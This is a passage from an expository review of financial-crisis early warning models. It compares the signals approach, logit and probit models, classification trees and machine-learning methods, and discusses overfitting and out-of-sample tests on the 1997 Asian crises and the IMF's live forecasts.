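| Country | Overvaluation | Money relative to reserves | Signals | z | Crisis probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
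| Both indicators typical | 50th | 50th | 0 | −2.00 | 12% |
| One extreme | 95th | 40th | 1 | −0.95 | 28% |
| Both fairly high | 88th | 88th | 0 | 0.28 | 57% |

The third country has the highest crisis risk but sets off no signal, while the second has half that risk and sets off one. With a probability threshold of 25 percent, the logit would raise an alarm for both, because it does so whenever the two percentiles add up to more than about 130. The level at which overvaluation triggers an alarm therefore depends on money relative to reserves. It is the 80th percentile when that ratio is at its median, and the 42nd when the ratio is at its 88th percentile.

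Kaminsky's composite index also turns several indicators into a probability, but it counts each indicator only after it has crossed its own threshold. The third country would score zero, in the band where a crisis followed only 10 percent of months. The probability for each band also changes with the data. According to the Bank of England review, the highest probability in Edison's extended dataset is 50 percent, compared with 96 percent in Kaminsky's table.

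The IMF's *Leading Indicators of Currency and Banking Crises* notes that estimating all the coefficients at once also accounts for overlap between indicators. If overvalued currencies usually come with large trade deficits, both will look like good indicators when tested separately, and the composite index will count both in full. A logit counts the second indicator only for the information it adds to the first.

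Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the Frankel–Rose model, a probit on annual data, for 1970 to 1996. For an otherwise average country, each percentage point of overvaluation added 0.17 percentage points to the probability of a currency crash, and each percentage point increase in foreign interest rates added 1 percentage point. With the threshold at 50 percent, the model caught 10 of 60 crashes and gave 6 false alarms. At 25 percent, it caught 26 and gave 31 false alarms. They then added a measure of openness to trade and replaced reserves relative to imports with reserves relative to broad money. At the 25 percent threshold, the new version caught 38 crashes and gave 41 false alarms, a large in-sample improvement. Neither version gave useful forecasts for 1997.

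### Does risk jump at the threshold?

With a threshold at the 90th percentile, the signals approach treats a country at the 89th percentile the same as one at the 10th, and a country at the 91st the same as one at the 99th. This makes sense if risk jumps at the threshold and is roughly flat on either side, but it discards information if risk rises steadily with the indicator.

Berg and Pattillo tested this in a companion paper by embedding the signals approach in a probit, with the same data and crisis definition as Kaminsky and her co-authors. For a single indicator, a test of this kind can take the following form, where x is the percentile, T is the threshold, I is 1 beyond the threshold and 0 otherwise, and F converts the sum into a probability:

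P(crisis) = F[a + bx + cI + dI(x − T)]

Here b is the slope below the threshold, c is the jump at the threshold, and d is the change in slope beyond it. If the signals approach is right, c is positive while b and d are zero. If risk rises smoothly, b is positive while c and d are zero. Both views are special cases of the same equation, so the estimates can show which fits better.

Berg and Pattillo found that the data did not generally support discrete thresholds and that probit models generally gave better forecasts. In-sample, the probit did better on both the noise-to-signal ratio and measures similar to the mean squared error of its probabilities. The gain may have been small, since *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* describes the probit as only slightly better than the signals approach.

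The result does not rule out thresholds in individual countries. If an attack on a currency can succeed only once reserves are low enough, risk might well jump at that point. But the point would depend on each country's debts and policies, so data pooled from many countries would show risk rising gradually. A threshold set at the same percentile for every country would then be too high or too low for most of them.

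*Autocorrelation-Corrected Standard Errors in Panel Probits* (Berg and Coke, 2004) sets out the resulting model. Its five variables are overvaluation, the current account relative to GDP, broad money relative to reserves, and the 12-month changes in reserves and in exports. They enter as percentiles, without thresholds. The sample covers 23 countries and 5,025 country-months, 16 percent of them pre-crisis.

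The original standard errors for this model, which measure the uncertainty in its coefficients, were much too small. The usual formula assumes that the months are independent, but the sample's roughly 800 pre-crisis months come from only about 70 crises. Consecutive months often precede the same crisis, and overvaluation hardly changes from one month to the next, so a model that misses a crisis in one month will probably miss it in the next. Berg and Coke simulated 500 similar datasets and found that the formula understated the true standard errors by up to a factor of four for the most persistent variables. An estimate that seemed to be four standard errors from zero might be only one away, which is weak evidence of an effect. After they corrected the standard errors in the real model, three of the five variables remained statistically significant, one narrowly missed significance, and the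 fifth was no longer significant.

Underestimating the standard errors does not bias the coefficients, so it does not affect the forecasts. It does affect tests like the one for thresholds, because it makes effects look significant too often. An apparent slope below the threshold would therefore be less certain than it seemed, and a failure to find a jump would be more convincing. Berg and Coke remark that the signals approach avoids the problem only because it produces no standard errors.

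The two approaches can also be combined. According to the Bank of England review, Goldman Sachs's GS-WATCH model turned most of its indicators into signals, then used those signals to estimate a crisis probability. This accounts for overlap between indicators but still discards the difference between a mild and an extreme reading.

### Thresholds that depend on other indicators

A classification tree keeps thresholds but lets each one depend on the indicators before it. Chamon, Manasse and Prati (2007), in *Can We Predict the Next Capital Account Crisis?*, built trees from more than 100 indicators to predict sudden reversals of private capital flows. They had 34 such crises in 49 countries between 1994 and 2005. One branch of a tree picks out countries that meet three conditions:

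- reserves cover less than 80 percent of short-term external debt plus the current account deficit
- external debt is above 24 percent of GDP
- that debt is not falling by at least 3 percent of GDP a year

A crisis followed in 21 percent of these cases, against 6 percent in the whole sample.

To build a tree, the algorithm tries every indicator at every possible threshold and keeps the split that best separates crises from calm periods. It scores each group by multiplying the number of observations by the share that are crises and the share that are not, and a lower total is better. Suppose 100 observations include six crises, for a score of 100 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 5.64. A split into 20 observations with five crises and 80 with one crisis lowers the total to 3.75 + 0.99 = 4.74. The algorithm then repeats the search within each new group.

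This score weights errors by their relative costs, so the weights affect which indicators the tree uses. Chamon and his co-authors weighted a missed crisis 7.7 times as heavily as a false alarm, to flag any group whose crisis rate was at least about 12 percent, twice the average. The c/(c + m) rule gives nearly the same threshold, 1/8.7, or 11.5 percent. Researchers using a probit usually estimate the model first and apply the weights only when they choose the probability threshold. Sarlin and von Schweinitz propose instead fixing the threshold in advance or choosing it as part of the estimation.

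Trees can pick up interactions that a simple logit would miss. Among countries with low reserves, crises occurred 14 percent of the time. The rate was 22.6 percent when the prices of a country's commodity exports were at least 13.5 percent below their historical average, and 2.8 percent otherwise. This split helps explain past crises but is of little use for forecasting, because it depends on prices in the crisis year, and neither price forecasts nor the previous year's prices worked as well.

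In-sample, the full tree caught 30 of the 34 crises, or 88 percent, compared with the 60 to 70 percent that Chamon and colleagues consider typical of earlier models. For each year from 2001 to 2003, they also fitted trees only to data from earlier years and tested them on that year's crises. These trees caught three of five crises in 2001, none of four in 2002 and both in 2003. Overall, they caught five of 11, or 45 percent, about half the in-sample rate.

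The size of a tree is also partly a matter of judgement, since a tree with enough splits can classify any past data perfectly. Chamon and his co-authors checked the size of theirs by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. This often favoured a tree with no splits, which would treat every country alike, or one with many splits, some of which made no economic sense. They often overruled these results. A small change in the data can also replace a whole branch, so they checked their choice of indicators with a random forest, which takes a majority vote among trees fitted to random samples of observations and indicators, in this case 1,000 trees.

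### Machine learning against logit

Economists later proposed random forests as standalone warning systems. Holopainen and Sarlin (2017) compared several methods out of sample and argued that neural networks and three other machine-learning methods could also improve on older models. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, reached the opposite conclusion with a dataset that they say has more crises, covering 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016.

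Researchers compared a logit with four machine-learning methods: single decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and nearest neighbours. A support vector machine draws a boundary, possibly curved, between pre-crisis and tranquil observations. The nearest-neighbours method finds the past quarters most similar to the current one and counts how many came before a crisis. The researchers used each method to predict whether a crisis would start in five to 12 quarters' time. The test period ran from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016, and they tuned the machine-learning methods only on earlier data.

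Several of the machine-learning methods fitted past crises almost perfectly, yet the logit outperformed them all in the test period. Many did worse than always or never warning. The result held across different crisis lists, sets of indicators and performance measures, including the AUC and usefulness. Beutel and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because flexible methods can fit the data so closely that they also learn details specific to particular crises. Their best model was a logit with ten variables, in which credit growth, asset price booms and external imbalances were the main warning signs.

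This is good evidence against trusting a method because it fits past data closely, but weaker evidence that logit will always perform better. About half of the pre-crisis observations fall in the test period, and many of them preceded the same global crisis of 2007–08.

Machine learning has done better on other data. In a sample of 100 advanced and emerging countries from 1970 to 2017, AdaBoost, which combines many simple models and gives extra weight to cases that earlier ones got wrong, beat a logit both in-sample and out-of-sample. The larger number of countries may have helped by giving it more crises to learn from. The choice of variables may also have helped. Two of the most important predictors were the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds and world economic growth. Because these are the same for every country in a given year, they can help identify a dangerous year but cannot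 by themselves show which countries are in danger.

How researchers evaluate the methods can also change the result. Beutel and his co-authors warn that using the same cross-validation to both tune and evaluate a model can seriously overstate its accuracy. Random cross-validation may also hold back one quarter before a crisis but train the model on the quarters on either side. A flexible model can then match the missing quarter to its neighbors instead of predicting the crisis. Testing on later years prevents this but leaves fewer crises for training.

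### What simple thresholds still offer

Berg and Pattillo note that thresholds fit the way officials already work, since they use rules of thumb such as a current account deficit above 5 percent of GDP or reserves below three months of imports. Anyone with data on the indicator can check whether a country has crossed its threshold, while checking a logit's output also requires the coefficients and data on every other variable.

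Simple thresholds are also easier to use when data are missing. In Berg and Pattillo's 23-country sample, the real exchange rate series covered 70 crises, share prices 44 and the ratio of lending to deposit rates only 29. With the signals approach, researchers can test each indicator on whatever data exist, whereas a standard regression drops any month in which even one variable is missing. A probit with all 15 original indicators could therefore use at most 29 crises. The advantage is smaller once researchers combine the signals. An indicator with no data adds nothing to the composite index, the same as one with a reassuring value, so countries with poor statistics can look safer than they are. Trees can also keep incomplete observations, and Chamon and his co-authors penalized indicators with gaps to keep them from dominating the first splits.

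A third advantage is that the reason for every signal is visible. If exports have fallen past their threshold, officials know what to investigate. But a logit's results can also be explained. In the invented example, the country with both indicators at the 88th percentile has a z that is 2.28 higher than the typical country's, and each indicator accounts for half of the difference, which is easy to explain to a finance minister. The majority vote of 1,000 trees is much harder to explain, and Chamon and his co-authors used their forest only as a check because they could not recover thresholds from it.

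Adding conditions can also remove a correct warning. When Chamon and his co-authors built a tree without the East Asian countries and then applied it to them, the first split, on reserves, put Thailand, Indonesia, Korea and the Philippines in a group with twice the crisis rate of the rest. The next conditions concerned overvaluation and government finances, which looked sound in all four countries, so the tree reclassified them as safe. The reserves threshold alone would have flagged them, though it was based partly on crises that came after 1997.

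## How thresholds overfit when crises are few

Berg and Pattillo's 23-country sample up to April 1995 covers 6,860 country-months but only about 70 crises. The score of each indicator's percentile threshold depends on what happened before those crises, and there are so few of them that luck can affect which indicators and thresholds look best.

### Thousands of months, a few dozen crises

Of the 6,860 months, 1,229 came within 24 months before a crisis, or about 18 per crisis. Those 18 months largely repeat one another, because most indicators change slowly and the same crisis decides whether all the signals were correct. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. If each crisis supplies m months, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n months are worth

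n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a ρ of 0.9, the 1,229 pre-crisis months hold about as much information as 77 independent months, and with a ρ of 0.5, about as much as 132. Berg and Coke found that the usual standard errors could be four times too small, which implies a similar reduction. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so if they are four times too small, the data hold a sixteenth of the information they seem to.

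Crises in different countries are not independent either. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 currency crises in 15 emerging economies between 1991 and 2010. Nine began between mid-1997 and the end of 1998, and another nine between the third quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009. Counting each wave as one event leaves 17. That count is too low for an indicator such as a country's reserves, which can still help explain why some countries avoided a wave that hit their neighbours. It is about right for world interest rates, which are the same for every country, so each wave tests them only once.

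### A low ratio from pure noise

Suppose a researcher tests 15 indicators unrelated to crises. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each indicator is beyond its threshold for all or none of a signal window, so each crisis counts as one draw. Assume also that tranquil months are so plentiful that an indicator's false-alarm rate equals the share of all months in which it signals.

If the threshold flags 10 percent of months and there are 20 crises, a useless indicator will catch two on average, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 1. But it has a 13 percent chance of catching four or more, and catching four gives a ratio of 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. Stock prices had about the same ratio in the original study. The researcher can also try thresholds that flag 5, 15 or 20 percent of months and keep the one with the lowest ratio. The table shows the chance of finding at least one ratio of 0.5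 or lower.

| Search | 20 independent crises | 70 independent crises |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator, one threshold | 13% | 1% |
| One indicator, best of four thresholds | 31% | 6% |
| 15 indicators, one threshold | 88% | 12% |
| 15 indicators, best of four thresholds | Over 99% | 63% |

Most of the gain from trying more thresholds comes from the strictest one. At 5 percent, two lucky hits out of 20 are enough to produce a ratio of 0.5. Minimizing the ratio therefore tends to select the thresholds supported by the least evidence.

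The real exchange rate passes this check easily. Even with 20 independent crises, the chance that any of 15 useless indicators would achieve a ratio as low as its 0.19 is about 1 in 200. Ratios around 0.5 are much less convincing. The table probably overstates the role of luck somewhat, because real indicators overlap and 15 of them amount to fewer than 15 independent tries. But researchers usually try more than four thresholds, as well as different windows and ways of measuring each indicator, which makes lucky results more likely.

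### Testing the signals approach against chance

El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2013), in *Predicting Financial Crises*, ran a test of this kind on real data. Their null hypothesis was that the indicators are uncorrelated with the probability of a crisis. They needed to know how low a noise-to-signal ratio, or how high a usefulness, the signals approach would find by chance if this were true.

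Shuffling the months at random would destroy the persistence that makes lucky streaks likely, so the three economists used bootstraps, which generate artificial histories by resampling the real one. von Schweinitz (2013) describes the method in *Modelling Macroeconomic Risk*, a dissertation that includes the paper. They resampled the crises, and resampled the indicators with a panel vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. Recombining the model's prediction errors gives random series that move much like the real ones but have no link to crises. The best scores in these artificial histories form the null distribution. If only 2 percent of those scores are as good as the real indicator's, luck is an unlikely explanation.

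The test covered currency and banking crises, Alessi and Detken's costly asset price booms, and the European debt crises. The results supported the method overall but were weaker for individual indicators. El-Shagi and colleagues concluded that earlier applications had given economically meaningful results, and that indicators with significant scores in-sample usually did similarly well out-of-sample. According to a draft by El-Shagi, Knedlik and von Schweinitz (2012), composite indexes added value even where most of their components were not significant on their own. This can happen because each component contains a little information and a lot of noise, and combining them cancels some of the noise.

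Weights can also be overfitted, however. In another chapter of the dissertation, von Schweinitz and Tobias Knedlik develop an index of debt crises for 11 euro-area countries. Their data contained only five crises, each in a different country. Weighting the indicators by their past usefulness worked hardly any better than weighting them equally, even on the data used to set the weights. Von Schweinitz and Knedlik recommended equal weights because the next debt crisis might have different causes.

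### Twelve informative indicators become eight

When Berg and Pattillo reran the original study on the same 20 countries and the same years, only eight of the 12 indicators it had found informative still had a noise-to-signal ratio below 1.

| Indicator | Original ratio | Ratio in the rerun | Crises covered in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.52 | 1.23 | 57 |
| Terms of trade | 0.77 | 1.42 | 58 |
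| Stock prices | 0.47 | 1.81 | 53 |
| Domestic minus foreign real interest rate | 0.77 | 1.97 | 44 |

All four indicators had data for fewer than 60 crises, while seven of the eight surviving indicators had data for at least 62. The eighth, the real interest rate, had data for only 44 but hardly changed.

Berg and Pattillo report that seemingly small revisions to the IMF's statistics could strongly affect the results. For example, the stock price indicator in the original study signaled in 17 percent of pre-crisis months and 8 percent of tranquil ones. If its signals lasted through whole pre-crisis windows, all the correct ones could have come from nine of the 53 crises. If new data or new crisis dates then eliminated the correct signals for six of those nine, the hit rate would fall to about 6 percent and the noise-to-signal ratio would rise above 1.

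Changing the countries in the sample changed the list of informative indicators again. The 23-country sample drops the five European countries and adds eight emerging economies. Eight indicators were again informative, but not the same eight. The money multiplier's ratio rose from 0.80 to 1.14, and the terms of trade returned to the list at 0.93. When a ratio is that close to 1, even a small change in the data can move it to the other side.

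### Thresholds that move when data arrive

An institution that runs a warning system will usually refit it as new data come in. Sarlin and von Schweinitz did this every quarter from 2005 to 2009 with a logit model of systemic financial crises that Marco Lo Duca and Tuomas Peltonen had built for 28 countries. Each time, they also searched again for the probability threshold with the lowest loss on past data. For a policymaker who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm (a µ of 0.8), the best threshold moved between roughly 13 and 28 percent. A country whose crisis probability stayed at 20 percent would have gone in and out of alarm only because the threshold moved. These movements had no systematic link to new crises and seemed to be mostly noise.

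Their first alternative is to fix the threshold at 1 − µ, or 20 percent here, before looking at any data. They also tried giving pre-crisis observations a weight of µ and tranquil ones 1 − µ when estimating the model, and then raising the alarm at 50 percent. The table compares the first alternative with the usual search for a threshold. Its last column comes from 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

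| Weight on misses (µ) | Loss, threshold re-optimized | Loss, threshold fixed | Loss, always or never warning | Chance that fixed does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.137 | 0.131 | 0.093 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 0.234 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.107 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.027 | 59% |

The fixed threshold had the lower loss in two of the four rows, including the one that Sarlin and von Schweinitz consider most realistic. They got similar results when they simulated data from a known process. The fixed threshold did better on average and in slightly more than half of the simulations, but in most cases the difference was not statistically significant. When they applied the comparison to Berg and Pattillo's currency crisis model, where crises are spread more evenly over time, re-optimizing did better over a wider range of preferences.

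The formula for the expected loss explains both the advantage and its small size. Its derivative, given earlier, simplifies to g(λ)[λ − (1 − µ)], where g(λ) is how often a probability of λ occurs. Close to the best threshold, the extra loss from using λ instead is therefore about

½ g(1 − µ) × [λ − (1 − µ)]²

The extra loss is never negative, so random movement of the threshold in either direction raises the loss on average. In any one test period, re-optimizing lowers the loss slightly if the best threshold for the new data happens to be on the same side of the fixed threshold as it was for the old data. About half the time it is on the other side, and re-optimizing raises the loss by more. But the extra loss grows with the square of the threshold's movement, so small movements add little. If all probabilities were equally common and µ were 0.8, a threshold of 28 percent instead of 20 would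 raise the loss from 0.080 to 0.083. The stronger argument for a fixed threshold is that officials can explain it, and that an alarm then always means the estimated risk has changed.

A fixed threshold does not help if the probabilities are wrong. Every loss in the table is worse than the loss from always warning or never warning. The model had learned from years in which 19 percent of observations were pre-crisis, but in the test 164 of 351 were (47 percent), so its probabilities were far too low. The model itself can overfit pure noise too. Sarlin and von Schweinitz fitted a probit to random events, for which the true usefulness was zero, and found a usefulness of 0.055 with 100 observations, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 10,000.

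### Revised data or a bad model?

Most out-of-sample tests use today's statistics for past years, although officials at the time had only early estimates and forecasts. A system could therefore fail in practice because of poor data or a poor model. To separate the two, Boonman and colleagues fitted a logit to the 33 crises up to 2010 and tested it on nine crises from 2011 to 2017, first with data as published in October 2018 and then with forecasts analysts had made four quarters earlier. The figures below are the share of pre-crisis quarters missed plus the false-alarm rate, in percent, so a system that always or never warned would score 100.

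| Alarm above a probability of | To 2010, revised data | From 2011, revised data | From 2011, forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.6 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| 20% | 15.1 | 37.3 | 46.2 |
| 25% | 13.8 | 32.6 | 43.1 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 52.9 | 55.8 |

Moving to new crises while keeping the revised data added 16 to 36 points. Replacing the revised data with forecasts added at most another 11. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the model, which had 15 coefficients and a constant estimated from only 33 crises. It missed the 2015 crises in Brazil and Malaysia with both the revised data and the forecasts.

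The comparison probably understates the harm from poor data. Boonman and colleagues had no forecasts for credit or currency overvaluation, so they used revised figures for both throughout. Overvaluation had the largest coefficient in the model, and revisions to estimated credit trends are a known problem for the credit-to-GDP gap. Forecasts also differ from first releases because a consensus forecast tends to smooth out extremes. The paper cites two studies of actual data revisions. One found that a banking crisis model did better with revised data than with first releases, and the other found that revisions significantly changed the estimates of a model for 54 emerging economies.

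Nine crises is also a very small test sample. At the 25 percent threshold, using forecasts reduced the number of correctly flagged quarters from 27 to 23 and made the model miss one more crisis entirely, Venezuela's in 2013. Seven of the nine indicators that Boonman and colleagues tested with the signals approach even did better on the new crises than on the crises used to set their thresholds. Inflation flagged all nine crises, but it also signaled in 96 percent of tranquil quarters.

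### Leaving out a country or a whole wave

Cross-validation makes more use of scarce crises, because each one is used for testing in turn. Researchers can leave out larger blocks of data to keep neighbouring months from falling on both sides of the split.

In cross-validation by country, researchers leave out one country's entire history, choose the thresholds using the other countries, score the result on the omitted country and repeat this for each country. This avoids splitting any signal window. It also guards against a model that only distinguishes crisis-prone countries from the rest. Venezuela had four of the 33 crises up to 2010, so a flexible model could score well by using Venezuela's usual inflation rate to identify it.

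When cross-validation leaves out one country, the rest of its crisis wave stays in the data. If Korea is left out, the data still include eight countries whose crises began within the same three quarters of 2008–09. A model that uses US interest rates to identify 2008 as a dangerous year will then predict Korea's crisis correctly without any information about Korea. Cross-validation by wave prevents this by leaving out all countries for the whole period, including those that had no crisis. However, each test removes a large part of the evidence, in this case nine of 33 crises, and there are only a few waves to leave out. Sarlin and von Schweinitz similarly resampled blocks of 12 consecutive quarters to preserve the links between countries and over time, but the data before their test period fill only about five such blocks.

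A ministry that wants to apply existing thresholds to a country outside the sample needs the test that leaves out countries, while one preparing for the next global shock needs the test that leaves out crisis waves. Either way, researchers must repeat the whole search for indicators, percentiles and weights each time they leave something out. If they first pick the best indicators on the full sample, the crises they later leave out have already influenced the result. Neither test removes hindsight that entered through the model's design, as when Tornell revised the Sachs–Tornell–Velasco model after 1997.

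## Tests on later crises: Asia in 1997 and the IMF's live record

Mexico's crisis prompted economists to propose new models shortly before the Asian crises of 1997, so hindsight about Asia could not have shaped the models. Berg and Pattillo asked how well someone using those models in late 1996 could have forecast the 1997 crises.

Berg and Pattillo tested three models that economists had proposed before 1997: the signals approach, though it was not published in a journal until 1998; the Frankel–Rose probit on annual data; and a model by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco that explained why Mexico's crisis hurt some emerging markets more than others in early 1995. They reproduced each model's published results as closely as they could, then re-estimated it on data from before the Thai crisis. The signals approach did best, which did not surprise them because it was the only one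 designed for forecasting.

### The signals approach on 460 country-months

Berg and Pattillo set the thresholds and weights on data up to April 1995. They used the composite index to calculate a crisis probability for 23 emerging markets in each of the 20 months from May 1995 to December 1996. Of these 460 country-months, 122 were followed by a crisis within 24 months.

With the cutoff at a probability of 50 percent, the model raised only six alarms. Five were correct, but it missed the other 117 pre-crisis months. At 25 percent it raised 83 alarms, of which 31 were correct and 52 false. A crisis followed 37 percent of the alarms and 24 percent of the months without an alarm. Placing 83 alarms at random would have produced about 22 correct ones, about nine fewer than the model.

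The table compares this result with the model's fit to the earlier data at the same 25 percent cutoff. In the last row, a miss counts as much as three false alarms, the weighting that suits this cutoff.

| | Fit to 1970–April 1995 | Test, May 1995–December 1996 | Test with two added variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 41% | 25% | 32% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
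| False-alarm share | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| Base rate | 18% | 27% | 27% |
| Relative usefulness | 18% | 4% | 9% |

The model's hit rate fell by more than a third in the test period. The false-alarm share is the same in the first two columns only because crises were more common in that period, so it overstates the model's robustness. At the old base rate, the test period's hit and false-alarm rates would have made almost three-quarters of the alarms false. The model still beat always warning, the better of the two simple policies, but by only 4 percent.

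Berg and Pattillo report that the alarms were better than guesswork and that the difference was statistically significant. If the alarms carried no information, a link with crises at least this strong would arise by chance only 1.4 percent of the time. But this calculation treats the 460 months as independent. No country could contribute more than 20 of the 122 pre-crisis months, so they came from at least seven countries, and probably not many more. If the data held only half as much independent information as the test assumes, that probability would rise to about 8 percent.

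The two added variables are the current account relative to GDP and the level of broad money relative to reserves. The original model included the growth of the money-to-reserves ratio but not its level, and it left out the current account. Many economists considered both variables important before 1997, so a forecaster in 1996 could have included them. But Berg and Pattillo chose them after the crisis, which they acknowledge departs from a pure out-of-sample test. The larger model caught 39 pre-crisis months at the 25 percent cutoff and raised no alarms at the 50 percent cutoff.

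### Which countries looked most at risk

Berg and Pattillo ranked the 23 countries by their average estimated probabilities over 1996 to test for vulnerability rather than timing. They compared this ranking with one based on severity, measured by each country's highest monthly exchange market pressure index in 1997. These are the nine countries with the most severe pressure.

| Country | Severity in 1997 | Predicted risk | Predicted risk, two added variables |
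|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Korea | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Malaysia | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Zimbabwe | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Colombia | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Philippines | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between the original model's ranking and the actual one was a respectable 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Half of the total squared difference between the rankings came from Thailand and Indonesia, which the model ranked too low, at 16th and 18th. The model did better with countries that had little trouble. Bolivia, Uruguay and Israel were among the six least affected, and all three tied with India for last place in predicted risk. This would have helped an institution decide which countries it could safely ignore, but the institution would probably have wrongly ignored Thailand as well.

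The monthly estimates give a similar picture. Argentina and Mexico, which escaped the crisis, stayed below 17 percent throughout 1996, but so did Thailand and Indonesia. Malaysia was mostly above 20 percent, and Korea was above 30 percent only in the first half of the year. The Philippines and Brazil were consistently above 30 percent, but neither had a crisis by the model's definition within the window. Treating both as plain errors is a little harsh, because the Philippines ranked eighth for severity and Brazil's crisis began in January 1999, just after the window for the last alarms closed.

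### Two models that did no better than guesswork

No country met the Frankel–Rose model's definition of a crash in 1997, so Berg and Pattillo could not score the model on timing. They could only compare rankings, as they did for the Sachs–Tornell–Velasco model. The last column below gives the chance of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two rankings were unrelated.

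| Model | Correlation with actual ranking | Chance if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Signals approach | 0.54 | 0.7% |
| Signals approach, two added variables | 0.60 | 0.3% |
| Frankel–Rose | 0.33 | 25% |
| Frankel–Rose, modified | 0.12 | 69% |
| Sachs–Tornell–Velasco | 0.11 | 61% |
| Sachs–Tornell–Velasco, best variant | 0.23 | 30% |

The Frankel–Rose model gave its highest crash probabilities to Peru and Uruguay, which ranked 21st and 22nd of 23 in severity on the pressure index. The modified version had fitted past crashes much better than the original, but its ranking for 1997 was worse.

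Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had a narrower aim. They took it as given that a shock had arrived, and tried to explain how badly each of 20 countries suffered between November 1994 and April 1995. In their account, investors attacked countries with weak banks or overvalued currencies, but only if reserves were low and the economy was in poor shape. Their equation has this form:

severity = β₁ + β₂R + β₃L + (β₄R + β₅L) × low reserves + (β₆R + β₇L) × weak fundamentals

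L is the growth of bank lending from 1990 to 1994, which stands in for weak banks. R is the real depreciation of the currency since the late 1980s, so a low R suggests overvaluation. "Low reserves" and "weak fundamentals" are each 1 if the description fits the country and 0 if not. In a country where both apply, a lending boom has an effect of β₃ + β₅ + β₇. The equation explained 69 percent of the variation in severity, but it fitted seven coefficients to data from 20 countries.

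Small changes weakened the model. When Berg and Pattillo used revised statistics, the effect of overvaluation in the most vulnerable countries was no longer statistically significant. When they added three countries, the share of variation explained fell to 44 percent. To forecast 1997, they kept the 1995 coefficients and moved every definition forward two years. The model then ranked Argentina as the second most exposed of the 23 countries, but its currency moved the least.

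They also re-estimated the model on the 1997 crises themselves, an advantage no forecaster could have had. It still fitted poorly, and somewhat worse than the signals approach had with thresholds from older data.

Tornell's 1998 revision seemed to reverse this verdict, since its coefficients were stable from one wave of crises to the next and it forecast the 1997 crises about as well as the signals approach did. But Berg and Pattillo had tried, without success, several variants that the original paper suggested, so the improvement depended on changes Tornell made after 1997. In a fairer test, Matthieu Bussière and Christian Mulder applied the revised model to the crises of 1998, and it performed poorly.

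### More favorable readings of the same crises

Kaminsky argued that the Asian crises were foreseeable and resembled earlier ones. She reported clear signs of distress as early as 18 months before the currencies collapsed. Her forecasts used thresholds based on data from 1970 to 1995, so they too were out-of-sample. But Berg and Pattillo point out that she did not test whether the forecasts were better than guesswork.

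That gap is serious because the four countries for which she reported forecasts, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, all came under heavy pressure in 1997. A system that raised the alarm everywhere would have done just as well on those four. Her results are also hard to reconcile with the low probabilities that Berg and Pattillo found for Thailand and Indonesia. The two versions used different countries, revised data and different lists of informative indicators, and any of these could have changed the estimates.

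Edison added countries to the original 20 and included global variables such as US interest rates and oil prices. She concluded that her model did "a fairly good job of anticipating some of the crises" of 1997 and 1998, and that the Asian economies had looked vulnerable months before July 1997. She also found that it frequently missed crises and predicted others that did not happen. She advised using it as a diagnostic tool to supplement ordinary monitoring of countries.

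Her evidence is closer to Berg and Pattillo's than her tone suggests, and they differ mostly in purpose. But the 25 percent cutoff did poorly even as a way to find countries that need a closer look. In the 1997 test, staff using it would have examined 18 percent of country-months and caught only a quarter of the pre-crisis months. A diagnostic tool would need a much lower cutoff, and would have to be judged on how many calm countries it added to the list for examination.

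### Compared with ratings, traders and analysts

Even a poor forecast can be the best one available, and Berg and Pattillo found few alternatives that would be harder to beat than guesswork. Moody's gave Thailand a negative outlook in February 1997, after years of stable or rising ratings, and did not downgrade the other Asian crisis countries until mid-1997 or later. Ilan Goldfajn and Rodrigo Valdés had found that currency traders' expectations did not help predict crises.

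Interest rates were not much better predictors. If investors expect a devaluation, they should demand higher interest to hold the currency, so the gap between domestic and foreign rates should widen before a crisis. In Berg and Pattillo's sample, the gap had a statistically significant relationship with later crises, but it fitted them much less well than the signals approach did, and its out-of-sample forecasts were not useful.

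In 1999, IMF staff began to make such comparisons on live forecasts, a stronger test than reconstructing what a model would have forecast for 1997. Berg and colleagues reviewed the records of four models. Two of them, the signals approach and the DCSD model, had long horizons, and the other two, from the private sector, had short ones. The DCSD model, named after the Fund's Developing Country Studies Division, is the five-variable probit that IMF researchers built after the Asian crisis. By 2000, according to Edison, the Fund was using it informally to brief management.

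Berg and colleagues found that one of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' scores for currency crisis risk. Their evidence on the other was unclear, and both short-horizon models generally performed poorly.

The comparison with analysts is more informative than the one with ratings. Credit ratings measure the risk of default, and a government can devalue without defaulting, so a currency model should have an advantage over them. The analysts' scores were meant to measure the same risk as the models. One statistical model did well against the analysts, and this is the best evidence in its favor from this period. But it was one of four models, and a good record is weaker evidence when several models were tested.

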